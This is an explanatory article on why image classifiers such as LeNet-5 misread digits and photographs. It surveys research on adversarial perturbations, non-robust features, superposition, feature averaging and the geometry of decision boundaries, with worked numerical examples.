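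The later paper traces one miss, a 2 that the network read as a 7. Its top stroke was rather horizontal and its slanted stroke rather steep, which matched the leading pattern for 7 well. The patterns for 2 mainly match a curve at the top and a line at the bottom, and this digit had only part of each. The network chose 7 because the evidence for 2 was weak and the evidence for 7 was strong. Negative patterns made little difference.

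The network reached the right answer differently for a badly drawn 5. The digit matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network got it right only because the negative patterns lowered the scores for 6 and 8 much more than the score for 5. It came close to misclassifying the digit, which you can't tell from the correct label alone.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues also tested whether the patterns affect the answer. They calculated masks from the leading patterns for 3, without running the network or training anything, and added them to images of other digits. The masks reduced accuracy significantly more than shuffled versions of the same masks did, and the network labelled more of the images as 3. A mask confined to edge pixels that are almost always blank also worked on a network trained without added noise, because that network had learned to use those pixels.

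The method doesn't work on LeNet-5 or any other network with ordinary units, so it can't explain a miss by a network already in use. A pattern can also have more than one meaning, because an image gets a high score if it matches either the positive or the negative part of the pattern, but not both. One of the patterns for 1 responds to 1s of different slants in this way. The number of patterns also grows exponentially with the number of bilinear layers.

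### Testing a named feature on new images

A feature that looks meaningful may not be what the network responds to. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) test this by using a named feature to predict new mistakes. They work with photographs because perturbations of single pixels usually look like noise, and people can learn little about the network from them.

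Their method starts with a network that generates realistic images. They adjust the network's internal activations until it produces a patch that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label when placed anywhere on any photograph. A penalty on fine-grained patterns keeps the patch from turning into noise. The patches that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles.

This suggested that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. But the patch might have worked through some pattern that people don't notice. Casper and colleagues therefore looked for a natural object with the same visible feature, and pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network had classified the original picture as a bee with 55% confidence. With the traffic light added, it classified the picture as a fly with 97% confidence.

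The test is more demanding than finding a plausible description, because the researcher has to understand the mistake well enough to reproduce it with other material. The success rate is less clear, because Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects for most of their examples and show the six photographs out of 50 in which the object had the greatest effect. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

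The same test would also work for the missed 4. If a small extra mark near the top seems to cause the miss, the researcher can copy that mark into 50 correctly read 4s and count how many the classifier then reads as 9s. As a control, the researcher can put the mark elsewhere in the same images. As with any altered digit, people have to confirm that the results are still 4s.

### Why a heat map is not a cause

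Heat maps are the most familiar way to explain an image classifier's answer. They colour each part of the image by how much it seems to matter, often using the slope of a logit with respect to each pixel. For the missed 4, the map might well highlight the top of the digit, where a person would look too.

A heat map doesn't show whether the network detected a loop or a gap in the highlighted region. Chowdhury and colleagues note that a popular kind of heat map tends to highlight similar regions for similar classes, so the maps for 4 and 9 may look much the same.

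A map of slopes can also miss the cause. If LeNet-5 had a unit that detected a closed top, and the unit's output was already near its upper limit, slightly changing the pixels that feed it would have almost no effect. The map would leave those pixels dark, even though the unit may be what pushed the margin below zero. The remedy is to change the highlighted region and measure the margin, then do the same for a dark region of equal size.

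### Activations that no digit produces

One weakness of changing activations directly is that it may create a combination that no real image produces. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with two features whose values for one class fill a circle of radius r. One image lies at the right-hand edge, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another at the top, at (0, r). Taking the horizontal value from the first and the vertical value from the second gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from the centre. They also found that three common methods for altering the activations of language models produced activations outside the natural range.

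The unnatural part is harmless if the next layer's weights cancel it, because the rest of the network then computes the same result as without it. But it can also activate a pathway that real images never use. The network might then output 4 for reasons unrelated to how it classifies digits, and the researcher would take that output as confirmation that the closed top caused the miss.

*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that checks for this problem in models that score text, and the same check would work for digits. The library records activations from ordinary inputs and measures how far an altered activation is from their average. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each quantity varies and which ones vary together. The library flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged change as suspect if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference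 the researcher is trying to explain.

For the invented 4, the check gives a reason to doubt the original repair. Suppose the values for closed top and open arms each average 0.5 across ordinary 4s and 9s, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and one nearly always falls as the other rises (a correlation of −0.95).

| Activations | Closed top | Open arms | Margin | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
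| Missed 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| Closed top lowered | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 5.4 |
| Reflected across the boundary | 0.36 | 0.83 | +1.9 | 1.8 |

Lowering the closed-top feature alone restores the 4, but it produces a digit whose top is neither closed nor open. Each feature's value is within one standard deviation of its average, but the combination is unnatural. Changing the closed-top and open-top features together restores the 4 and stays within the range of real digits.

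A cutoff of 2 is reasonable for two features but far too strict for a whole layer, because the distance grows with the number of features. For the 84 numbers in LeNet-5's last hidden layer, a typical natural activation would be about √84, or 9.2, from the average if the activations followed a bell curve. A better cutoff is the distance that only 1% of ordinary digits exceed, measured on digits that the researcher didn't use to calculate the average.

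## Testing whether the learned features are the cause

Tracing a miss can show which activations pushed the margin below zero, but not why training produced features that a small change to the image can disturb. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is that networks learn faint patterns in images that predict the label well but that people don't see. The second is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so changing some features disturbs others. The third is feature averaging, in which training merges distinct features into one that is easier to disturb.

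According to these three explanations, the cause lies in the images, the size of the layer and the training procedure, respectively. A researcher can test one explanation by changing the factor it names and keeping the other two the same.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. Let the label y be +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 5, with each feature f scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the data. The paper then defines two quantities.

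- The usefulness of f is the average of y × f(x) over all images x. A feature is useful if this is positive.
- The robust usefulness of f is the average of the lowest value of y × f(x + r) that any allowed perturbation r can produce.

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but has negative robust usefulness, because a perturbation can make it point to the wrong class.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier makes two independent measurements of each image. Within each class, both measurements follow a bell curve. The plain one averages 1 for 3s and −1 for 5s, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint one averages 0.1 for 3s and −0.1 for 5s, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A perturbation may change each measurement by up to 0.15.

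| Measurement | Accuracy if used alone | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 84% | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Faint | 98% | 0.89 | −0.45 |

The faint measurement predicts the label better because its averages for 3s and 5s are four standard deviations apart, compared with two for the plain measurement. The most accurate way to combine the measurements is to weight each by its average for 3s divided by its variance, which gives the plain one a weight of 1 and the faint one a weight of 40. A positive total score means 3, and a negative one means 5. A typical 3 scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering its faint measurement by 0.15 changes the score to 1 + 40 × (−0.05) = −1, so the classifier labels the image a 5.

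This classifier is right on 98.7% of ordinary images but would be right on only 84% without the faint measurement, so training that rewards accuracy alone favours this fragile feature. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this two-class model and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. A change can be tiny in pixel space but large compared with how much the data normally vary in that direction.

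### The relabelled photographs

If non-robust features predict the label, a network trained on them alone should be able to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

1. Train an ordinary network on photographs with their correct labels.
2. Pick a new label for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
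3. Change the photograph slightly so that the network gives it the new label. People still see a dog.
4. Store the changed photograph with its new label.
5. Train a second network on the stored photographs alone.
6. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

Almost all of the second network's training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the perturbations worked only because of quirks in the first network, the second would learn nothing useful for classifying ordinary photographs.

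| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from reduced ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, but the 43.7% is more impressive than that comparison suggests, because the fixed rule makes the visible features misleading. A network that relied on them would learn to label dogs as cats and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong.

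Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features, using a network that adversarial training had made harder to fool. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to the training photograph. The rebuilt photographs keep the features that this network uses, while other features should no longer predict the label.

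They then trained a new network on the rebuilt photographs in the ordinary way. It was accurate on the original test set and much harder to fool than usual. When they rebuilt the photographs using an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to perturbations. The training procedure was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the images. But the first set of images was rebuilt using a network that had gone through adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show how to get robust features from photographs without such training.

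This account also explains why the same perturbation fools different networks, since networks trained on similar images should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on photographs that they had changed to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled by a fixed rule. Designs that learned more from these photographs were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the prediction, although five designs is a small sample.

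### Objections to the experiment

In 2019, the online journal Distill published a discussion of the paper, including a reply by Gabriel Goh about leakage. A perturbation towards "cat" may add a visibly cat-like trace, and a network trained on the random labels could learn from these traces. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh found leakage could account for a small amount of test accuracy. The fixed-rule version is less open to this objection because the dog is still far more visible than any trace of a cat, and learning from the dog would lead the network to the wrong answer.

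Goh also showed that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. Adding a large, fragile quantity to a visible feature that predicts the label produces a sum that is still useful on average but that a small perturbation can reverse. The sum counts as a non-robust feature even if the fragile quantity has nothing to do with the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but point out that a network trained on relabelled photographs could not have learned to classify ordinary ones if the perturbations had changed only such uninformative quantities.

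Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. A second network trained on images with these perturbations doesn't learn to classify well. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit peculiarities of a single network rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues agree that non-robust features need not be the only cause. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since the same perturbations failed both to transfer and to train a useful classifier.

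The experiment used photographs, whose fine textures and colours may predict the label in ways that features of digit images can't, so the accuracies may be different on MNIST.

### Recognisable shapes inside the perturbations

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) argues that many perturbations contain shapes people can recognise, but that noise hides them and the perturbation from each network contains only part of a shape. Averaging perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and fill in the missing parts.

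Menn and colleagues made ten noisy copies of each of 200 photographs and computed a perturbation for every copy on each of 270 networks. For each photograph, the average of the 2,700 perturbations often looked like a faint negative of the object. Adding it to the photograph lowers the object's contrast, an effect they call masking. When they aimed for a particular wrong class, the averaged perturbation could instead add features of that class, such as a larger, redder crest on a hen changed towards a cock.

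To test whether people could recognise the shapes, the researchers inverted and rescaled the averaged perturbations and showed them without the photographs. Participants chose among 20 classes, so guessing would give an expected accuracy of 5%. Their average accuracy was 80.7%, after excluding the best and worst participant in each group of twelve. The researchers ran this test for only one attack method. A VGG-16 network that had not contributed to the average recognised 56% of the same averaged perturbations, but only 5.5% of those computed from a single network.

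The averaged perturbations also fooled networks much more often. The test networks classified about 82% of the unchanged photographs correctly. When no pixel changed by more than 0.02, perturbations from a single network lowered the accuracy of other networks to 63.3%, while averaged perturbations lowered it to 13.2%. Averaging keeps what the networks have in common, so this result fits the idea that shared features cause transfer.

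Menn and colleagues then split the averaged perturbations along the outline of the object. The part inside the outline alone lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%. The part outside alone lowered it only to between 61% and 69%, even though it covered more area. This is weaker evidence than the recognition test because they counted everything inside the outline as recognisable, including any remaining noise. Changing the object would also probably lower accuracy more than changing the background, whether or not the change had a recognisable shape.

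The MNIST experiment used 101 networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights, with 100 used to produce perturbations and one kept for testing. Shapes were visible even in perturbations from a single network. An averaged perturbation for an image of a 1 contained a blurred 4 with one attack method and a clear 7 with another.

| Attack method | Perturbations from one network recognised as the original digit | Averaged perturbations recognised as the original digit |
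| --- | --- | --- |
| BIM, many small gradient steps | 18% | 57% |
| CW, a search for a small change | 46% | 44% |
| DeepFool, steps towards the nearest boundary | 17% | 68% |

These answers came from the test network, and no panel of people read the digits. Still, the faint 7 in a perturbed 1 suggests that some errors on digits depend on the same strokes that people use, drawn too faintly to change a person's answer.

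Menn and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the relabelling experiment. A dog image changed towards "cat" may contain a faint but real cat shape, and the second network could learn from it. The feature would then be non-robust because the network gives too much weight to a faint version of it, not because people could never recognise it. They don't rule out other causes, and the shapes that appear after averaging 2,700 perturbations may account for only a small part of any single perturbation.

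### Features that share dimensions

In superposition, each feature has its own direction in the layer, and the directions overlap. Suppose every direction has length 1. The layer's reading of a feature is then

reading of feature j = amount of j + sum over the other features i of (amount of i × cosine of the angle between i and j).

The amounts are what the image contains, and the sum is interference. The interference is zero if all directions are perpendicular, which requires at least as many dimensions as features.

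Three features fit in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so raising each of two features by d changes the reading of the third by −0.5d − 0.5d = −d, even though the amount of the third feature hasn't changed. If that reading starts at 1.0 and the next layer responds only to readings above 0.5, raising the other two features by 0.6 lowers it to 0.4, and the next layer no longer detects the third feature.

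However, this arrangement is harmless if the three features are whole digits and the network outputs the one with the highest reading. Every difference between two readings is exactly 1.5 times the difference between the amounts, so the ranking stays correct. A fourth digit makes a wrong answer possible. If 3 points right, 5 up, 8 left and 9 down, opposite directions have a cosine of −1 and neighbouring ones a cosine of 0. Suppose an image contains only evidence for 3, and we then raise the evidence for 5 and 8 by 0.6 each.

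| Digit | Evidence before | Reading before | Evidence after | Reading after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

The image still contains more evidence for 3 than for any other digit, but the added evidence for 8 causes the network to misclassify it as 5.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied networks of this kind in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input lists some pieces of evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the input into fewer numbers than there are classes, then produces one logit per class. Because the correct class can be calculated from the input, they could check exactly whether a perturbation had changed it. For digits, that check requires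 a panel of readers.

They worked out which perturbation of a given L2 norm shifts the margin the most. This perturbation changes each piece of evidence in proportion to the overlap between that evidence's direction and the difference between the two classes' directions. In the example with four digits, the best perturbation for turning 3 into 5 raises the evidence for 5 and 8 and lowers the evidence for 3 and 9, all by the same amount. If every digit had its own dimension, changing the evidence for 8 and 9 would not shift the margin.

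A gradient-based search found perturbations close to the predicted ones. The cosine similarity between them was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the researchers removed superposition by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples in this task.

The same experiment suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% worked. When neighbouring classes in a fixed circular order tended to occur together, the networks arranged the classes in almost the same way, and 98% worked. The two halves of MNIST that Szegedy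 and colleagues used have similar correlations between features, which could be why enlarged perturbations made for a network trained on one half often fooled a network trained on the other.

### Superposition in image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between how many features a network stores per dimension and how vulnerable it is to adversarial attacks, and they tested it in both directions. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them, so they measured reconstruction errors rather than wrong labels. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training led networks to store fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially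 trained one.

Vulnerability seems to depend on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are. It dipped temporarily when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis estimated it indirectly in ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features chosen from a long list. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't think of another reason for the smaller errors, but there may be one.

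Gorton and Lewis also counted the features that adversarial examples activate. In the last stage of the ordinary network, clean photographs activated about 126 features, adversarial examples found in many small steps activated 351, and those made with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, activated 128. The increase to 351 fits the idea that attacks combine many interfering features. The one-step result fits it less well, although they point out that this method is also a weaker attack.

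Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the logits of a vision transformer, which let them set one part of the superposition in real classifiers. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed the logits of classes other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with predictions based on the overlaps between class directions. In one case, a perturbation that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the logit for horse and raised the logit for ship.

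| Size of the narrow layer, as a share of the number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10: correlation with the prediction | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy on unchanged photographs | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100: correlation with the prediction | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100: accuracy on unchanged photographs | 66.3% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |

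The correlations are high partly because the logits depend linearly on the narrow layer. Any attack that moves the layer straight from "truck" towards "car" will therefore shift the other logits by exactly the predicted amounts. The result shows that attacks move a narrow layer in roughly this direction, but it does not show that the overlaps are why such small pixel changes succeed. Attacks also succeeded on CIFAR-10 when the layer had one dimension per class, where overlaps between class directions explain little of the attacks' form.

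Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, which may be superposition in a small layer and something else in a large one.

LeNet-5's modern version computes ten logits from 84 numbers, so each digit could have its own direction. The network may still have superposition, because its earlier layers may store more stroke features than they have dimensions, and a layer may not use all its dimensions. In a transformer without a narrow layer, Stevinson and colleagues found that a heavier penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions used from 29 to 6, while the correlation with the predicted interference rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In Szegedy and colleagues' linear digit classifiers, a heavier penalty was associated with greater resistance to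 perturbations, so the penalty's effect may depend on the network.

### Features that training averages together

Superposition can result from a lack of room, but training may merge features even when there is plenty. *Feature Averaging* proves this for data made of k clusters, such as different ways of writing digits, which belong to two classes of similar size. The proof makes these assumptions:

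- The cluster centres are all the same distance from zero and exactly perpendicular to one another, and the images scatter around them in a bell curve.
- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training changes only that layer, starting from very small weights.
- The number of pixels grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, and the number of training images at least as fast as the seventh.

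Under these conditions, gradient descent gives each hidden unit nearly the same weight for every cluster in its class. The network classifies almost all new images correctly, but a perturbation much shorter than the distance between clusters can make it misclassify almost all of them.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are ten clusters, five for each of two classes, and that every cluster centre is a vector of length √D, where D is the number of pixels. An image's match with a centre is 1 if the image lies exactly on that centre and 0 if it lies on another. The averaging network adds the matches with the five centres of the first class and subtracts the matches with the five centres of the second, so an image on a centre of the first class scores 1.

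Subtracting a tenth of every first-class centre from the image and adding a tenth of every second-class centre lowers the first sum from 1 to 0.5 and raises the second from 0 to 0.5. The score is then 0, and any further change in this direction produces a miss. The perturbation has a length of only 0.32√D because it is the sum of ten small perpendicular changes.

A network with a separate unit for each cluster can resist this. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* constructs one in which each unit outputs 4 × match − 2, or zero if that is negative. The output of the image's own unit falls from 2 to 1.6, while the second-class units stay at zero because 4 × 0.1 − 2 is negative. The answer changes only when the image has moved halfway to a second-class centre, a distance of 0.71√D. A change less than half that size fools the averaging network, and the ratio between the two distances grows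 with the square root of the number of clusters.

The perturbation in this example depends on the clusters and the image's class, but not on the particular image or network. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* proves that this is also true for the networks it studies, whatever their width. One perturbation therefore fools a network on most images of a class, and also fools other networks trained on the same kind of data. The proof works even when the cluster centres are only nearly perpendicular, and it covers new images, whereas an earlier proof by Vardi and colleagues covered only the training images.

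MNIST is far from meeting these assumptions. Because pixel values are never negative, two digits are exactly perpendicular only if no pixel contains ink in both, and 3s and 8s have many inked pixels in common. Even the looser condition in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* requires a cosine below 0.01 between the centres of ten clusters. *Feature Averaging* notes that its conditions were chosen to make the calculations manageable and may be stricter than necessary.

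If averaging is the cause, labels that tell the clusters apart should help. *Feature Averaging* proves that training the network to identify the cluster, then converting its prediction to one of the two classes, gives each unit a single cluster's feature and the network nearly the best possible resistance to being fooled. Detailed labels don't guarantee this outcome. Other networks also identify every cluster correctly but are still easy to fool, so the result depends on which network gradient descent reaches.

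Li, Pan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish odd from even MNIST digits. They trained some networks on only those two labels and others on the ten digit labels. To get an odd-or-even answer from the ten-label networks, they added five of the logits and subtracted the other five. As the allowed perturbation grew, the ten-label networks kept higher accuracy than the two-label ones. The same happened on CIFAR-10 when the researchers merged its ten classes into two.

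This result matches the prediction, but it doesn't prove that averaging caused the difference, because ten labels also teach a network more about the images. On CIFAR-10, the researchers did examine the last layers' weights. With two labels, units had similar weights for all five classes that shared a label, while with ten labels, each group of units mostly matched its own class. But a network trained with ten labels still misreads 3s, so a closer test for digits would label the styles within each digit, such as 7s with and without a crossbar.

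### Telling the causes apart

None of these accounts was developed to explain misses on negative images. The table includes negative images because a full explanation of missed digits would have to cover both the smallest and the largest changes to an image.

| Account | Small perturbations | Transfer between networks | Misses on negatives | Most distinctive result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
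| Non-robust features | They reverse faint patterns that predict the label | Similar data teach networks the same patterns | Not explained, since the definition covers only the perturbations it allows | A network trained on relabelled photographs classifies ordinary ones |
| Superposition | They change many overlapping features at once | Similar data produce similar overlaps | Possible if negatives activate unusual combinations of features, but untested | With one dimension per class, the artificial task had no adversarial examples |
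| Feature averaging | They disturb every feature in the average slightly | The same clusters produce the same averages | Not explained, since the theorem covers only short perturbations | Labels for individual clusters make the trained network robust |

Transfer is poor evidence for choosing between the accounts because all three predict it. Misses on negative images don't favour any of them either, since a feature can be robust to every small perturbation and still depend on whether the digit is lighter or darker than its background, which never varied in the training images.

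Each cause can also make a classifier easy to fool without the other two. The classifier with a plain and a faint measurement stores them separately and doesn't average them, yet a small change fools it. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, every piece of evidence counts equally towards the correct class, so there are no faint patterns to exploit, and the shortage of dimensions alone makes the network vulnerable. In the setting of *Feature Averaging*, the network has room for a separate unit per cluster and the data contain robust features, but training still averages the clusters together.

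The causes probably combine in a real network. An averaged feature meets the definition of a non-robust feature, and *Feature Averaging* presents its theorem as a case in which training produces such features although better ones exist. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because perturbations activate interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images. If so, superposition explains how a small change to the pixels can imitate a useful feature. The accounts imply different fixes. Removing faint patterns from the images should help if they are the main cause, but it would do little if the network's layers are too small or if training merges features that are separate in the images.

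One could compare the three explanations on MNIST by training copies of the same convolutional network with one change in each: filtering the training digits, widening the hidden layers, or labelling the writing styles within each digit. One would then measure the smallest perturbation that makes each copy misread the same test digits, keeping accuracy on unchanged digits as equal as possible across the copies. Widening the layers is the least clear-cut test, because a wider network may store more features without reducing their overlap.

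## The shape of a learned digit category in pixel space

The images that people read as a 3 form one region of pixel space, and the images that a network labels 3 form another. Nearly all ordinary test digits are in both regions or in neither, but a false negative is only in the people's region and a false positive is only in the network's. Where the network's boundary runs, and what other images lie inside it, is a separate question from which features cause these mismatches.

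### What 60,000 labels leave open

The training set contains 60,000 labeled points in pixel space, about 6,000 of them 3s. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2^784, or about 10^236, possible 784-pixel images.

The gaps begin right next to the training digits. A black-and-white 3 has 784 neighbours that differ from it in one pixel, and about 2.4 trillion that differ in exactly five. Five stray specks rarely change how a person reads a digit, so nearly all of those images fall in the region that people read as a 3. The network also labels each of these images, and the label depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and how training changed them.

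In *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*, Skycak trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST. For individual units, Skycak calculated the pixel pattern that should activate the unit most, and these patterns looked like random noise. Averages of the dataset's images, weighted by how strongly the unit responded to each, looked much more like the patterns one would expect a digit detector to respond to. Skycak attributes the noise-like patterns to the random starting weights, which training corrects only as far as needed to classify the digits, so the response to other pixel patterns hardly changes. Adding the noise-like pattern for a unit that detects 0 to an image of a 7 made the network output 0.

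This is an informal experiment on one network. For the deeper units, the calculation multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results, ignoring that some units on a path may be switched off. But the explanation fits the algebra of linear classifiers, where the weight of an always-blank pixel keeps its starting value unless a penalty shrinks it.

### Why noise rarely reaches a nearby boundary

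An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, which moves the image a distance of about 1.62, was enough to fool the 100-unit network of Szegedy and colleagues. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel moves the image farther, by 2.8, but caused no errors on the training digits.

If the boundary is flat near the image, only movement straight towards it matters. Random noise of length 2.8 is spread evenly over 784 perpendicular directions, so its standard deviation along any one of them is 2.8 ÷ √784 = 0.1. The boundary is about 16 standard deviations away, so noise will almost never reach it.

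| Noise per pixel | Total distance moved | Standard deviations to a flat boundary | Predicted errors | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 16 | practically none | 0% |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 5.4 | about 1 in 30 million | 5% |

The prediction is badly wrong for the stronger noise. One likely reason is that 1.62 is an average, and some digits are much closer to the boundary than others. If 30% of the digits were only 0.3 from it and the rest 2.19, the average would still be 1.62, but noise of 0.3 would cause errors on 4.8% of all digits and noise of 0.1 on only 0.04%. These distances are invented, but they show that a wide spread could account for both results. The search for a perturbation also gives only an upper limit on the distance, so some boundaries may be closer than measured.

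The test digits give some support for this. Noise of 0.1 raised the error of three similar networks from about 2% to between 2.6% and 2.8%. That couldn't happen if every digit were 16 standard deviations from a flat boundary.

Curvature may matter too. Suppose the network's region for a digit is a ball, with the image 1.62 inside its surface. Noise moves the image almost entirely at right angles to the shortest way out. By Pythagoras, a sideways movement of 8.4 takes the image out of the ball if the radius is less than about 22.6, and a movement of 2.8 does so if the radius is less than about 3.2. A ball with a radius between these values would give almost no errors at noise of 0.1 and errors on almost every attempt at 0.3. Since 95% of the digits were still classified correctly at the stronger noise, their regions can't be balls of that size, but a gentle curve in some directions could still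 add a few errors.

Noise can also give a blank pixel a negative value, even though a pixel can't hold less than no ink. If the researchers reset negative values to zero, noise of 0.3 would add an average of 0.12 to each blank pixel. Because these additions are all positive, they wouldn't cancel, and together they would move the image about 3 units in one fixed direction. The calculation for random noise leaves out this shift.

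### Pockets or a broad boundary

A flat boundary makes errors rare under noise without any pockets, so the rarity of those errors does not show that misses lie in the small "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues pictured.

Tanay and Griffin illustrated such pockets with a classifier of numbers instead of images. It correctly labels irrational numbers as positive or negative but mislabels rational ones. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier is almost always right, yet every number has misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin objected that the example doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Goodfellow and colleagues and Paiton and colleagues found broad regions of wrong answers, which is also evidence against the pockets.

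Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that a broad, nearby boundary can escape random testing. In their simplest model, each class fills a ball of radius 1 in a space of n dimensions. The two centres are 2ε apart, so the balls overlap heavily, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. If the points are spread evenly through each ball, three limits hold:

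- The share of points with the right label is at least 1 − ½(1 − ε²)^(n/2).
- The share of points for which some change of length δ gives the wrong label is at least 1 − ½(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2).
- The chance that a random change of length up to δ gives the wrong label is at most (1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

With 784 dimensions, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.2, the classifier is right on at least 99% of points, but a change of 0.2 can fool it on at least 99% of them. The upper limit on the share of points misclassified after a random change is 6.5%. A direct calculation puts the share at about 0.3%, barely more than the 0.25% misclassified without any change. High dimension makes this possible because nearly all the points in each ball lie close to a flat slice through its centre, so they are almost the same distance from the boundary.

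Sutton and colleagues also tested networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For each photograph whose label a small constructed perturbation could change, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several lengths. Even random perturbations ten times as long as the constructed one mostly failed to change the label, although they made the aeroplane hard to make out.

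The theorem convincingly explains why random tests miss a nearby boundary, but the two-ball model assumes that the boundary is near. The model's flat boundary is also the best possible one for those two balls, so a point that crosses it really is more likely to belong to the other class, whereas a perturbed 3 that people still read as a 3 has crossed a boundary that is in the wrong place. Sutton and colleagues extend their results to other distributions and curved boundaries. They also warn that the limit on random errors behaves differently when the noise per pixel is fixed, because the noise's total length then grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

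### Boundaries tilted along the data

Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary is near the images because it tilts along directions in which the images hardly vary. To measure the tilt, they compared each classifier with one that assigns an image to the class whose average image is nearest. The boundary of this nearest-average classifier crosses the line between the average 3 and the average 7 at its midpoint, at a right angle. If another flat boundary passes through the same midpoint but is tilted relative to the first, its distance from the average 3 shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries.

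Researchers trained support vector machines to separate MNIST's 3s from its 7s, using seven penalties on large weights, from strong to weak. These machines are linear classifiers that seek a wide gap between two classes. The strongest penalty gave a boundary tilted by 4.8% of a right angle, and the weakest gave a tilt of 92%. Because distance to the boundary scales with the cosine of the tilt, the average 3 would be about eight times closer to it at 92% than with no tilt.

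Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. As the penalty weakened further, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. The weights also came to depend more on pixel combinations that vary little in the data, and the perturbations looked more like random noise. None of the classifiers tilted along combinations that never vary, since these can't help fit any training image.

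The evidence is strong for linear classifiers. For deep networks, Tanay and Griffin only hypothesized that some nonlinear equivalent of tilting occurs, and Goodfellow and colleagues' trials with weight penalties give little support to overfitting as the cause.

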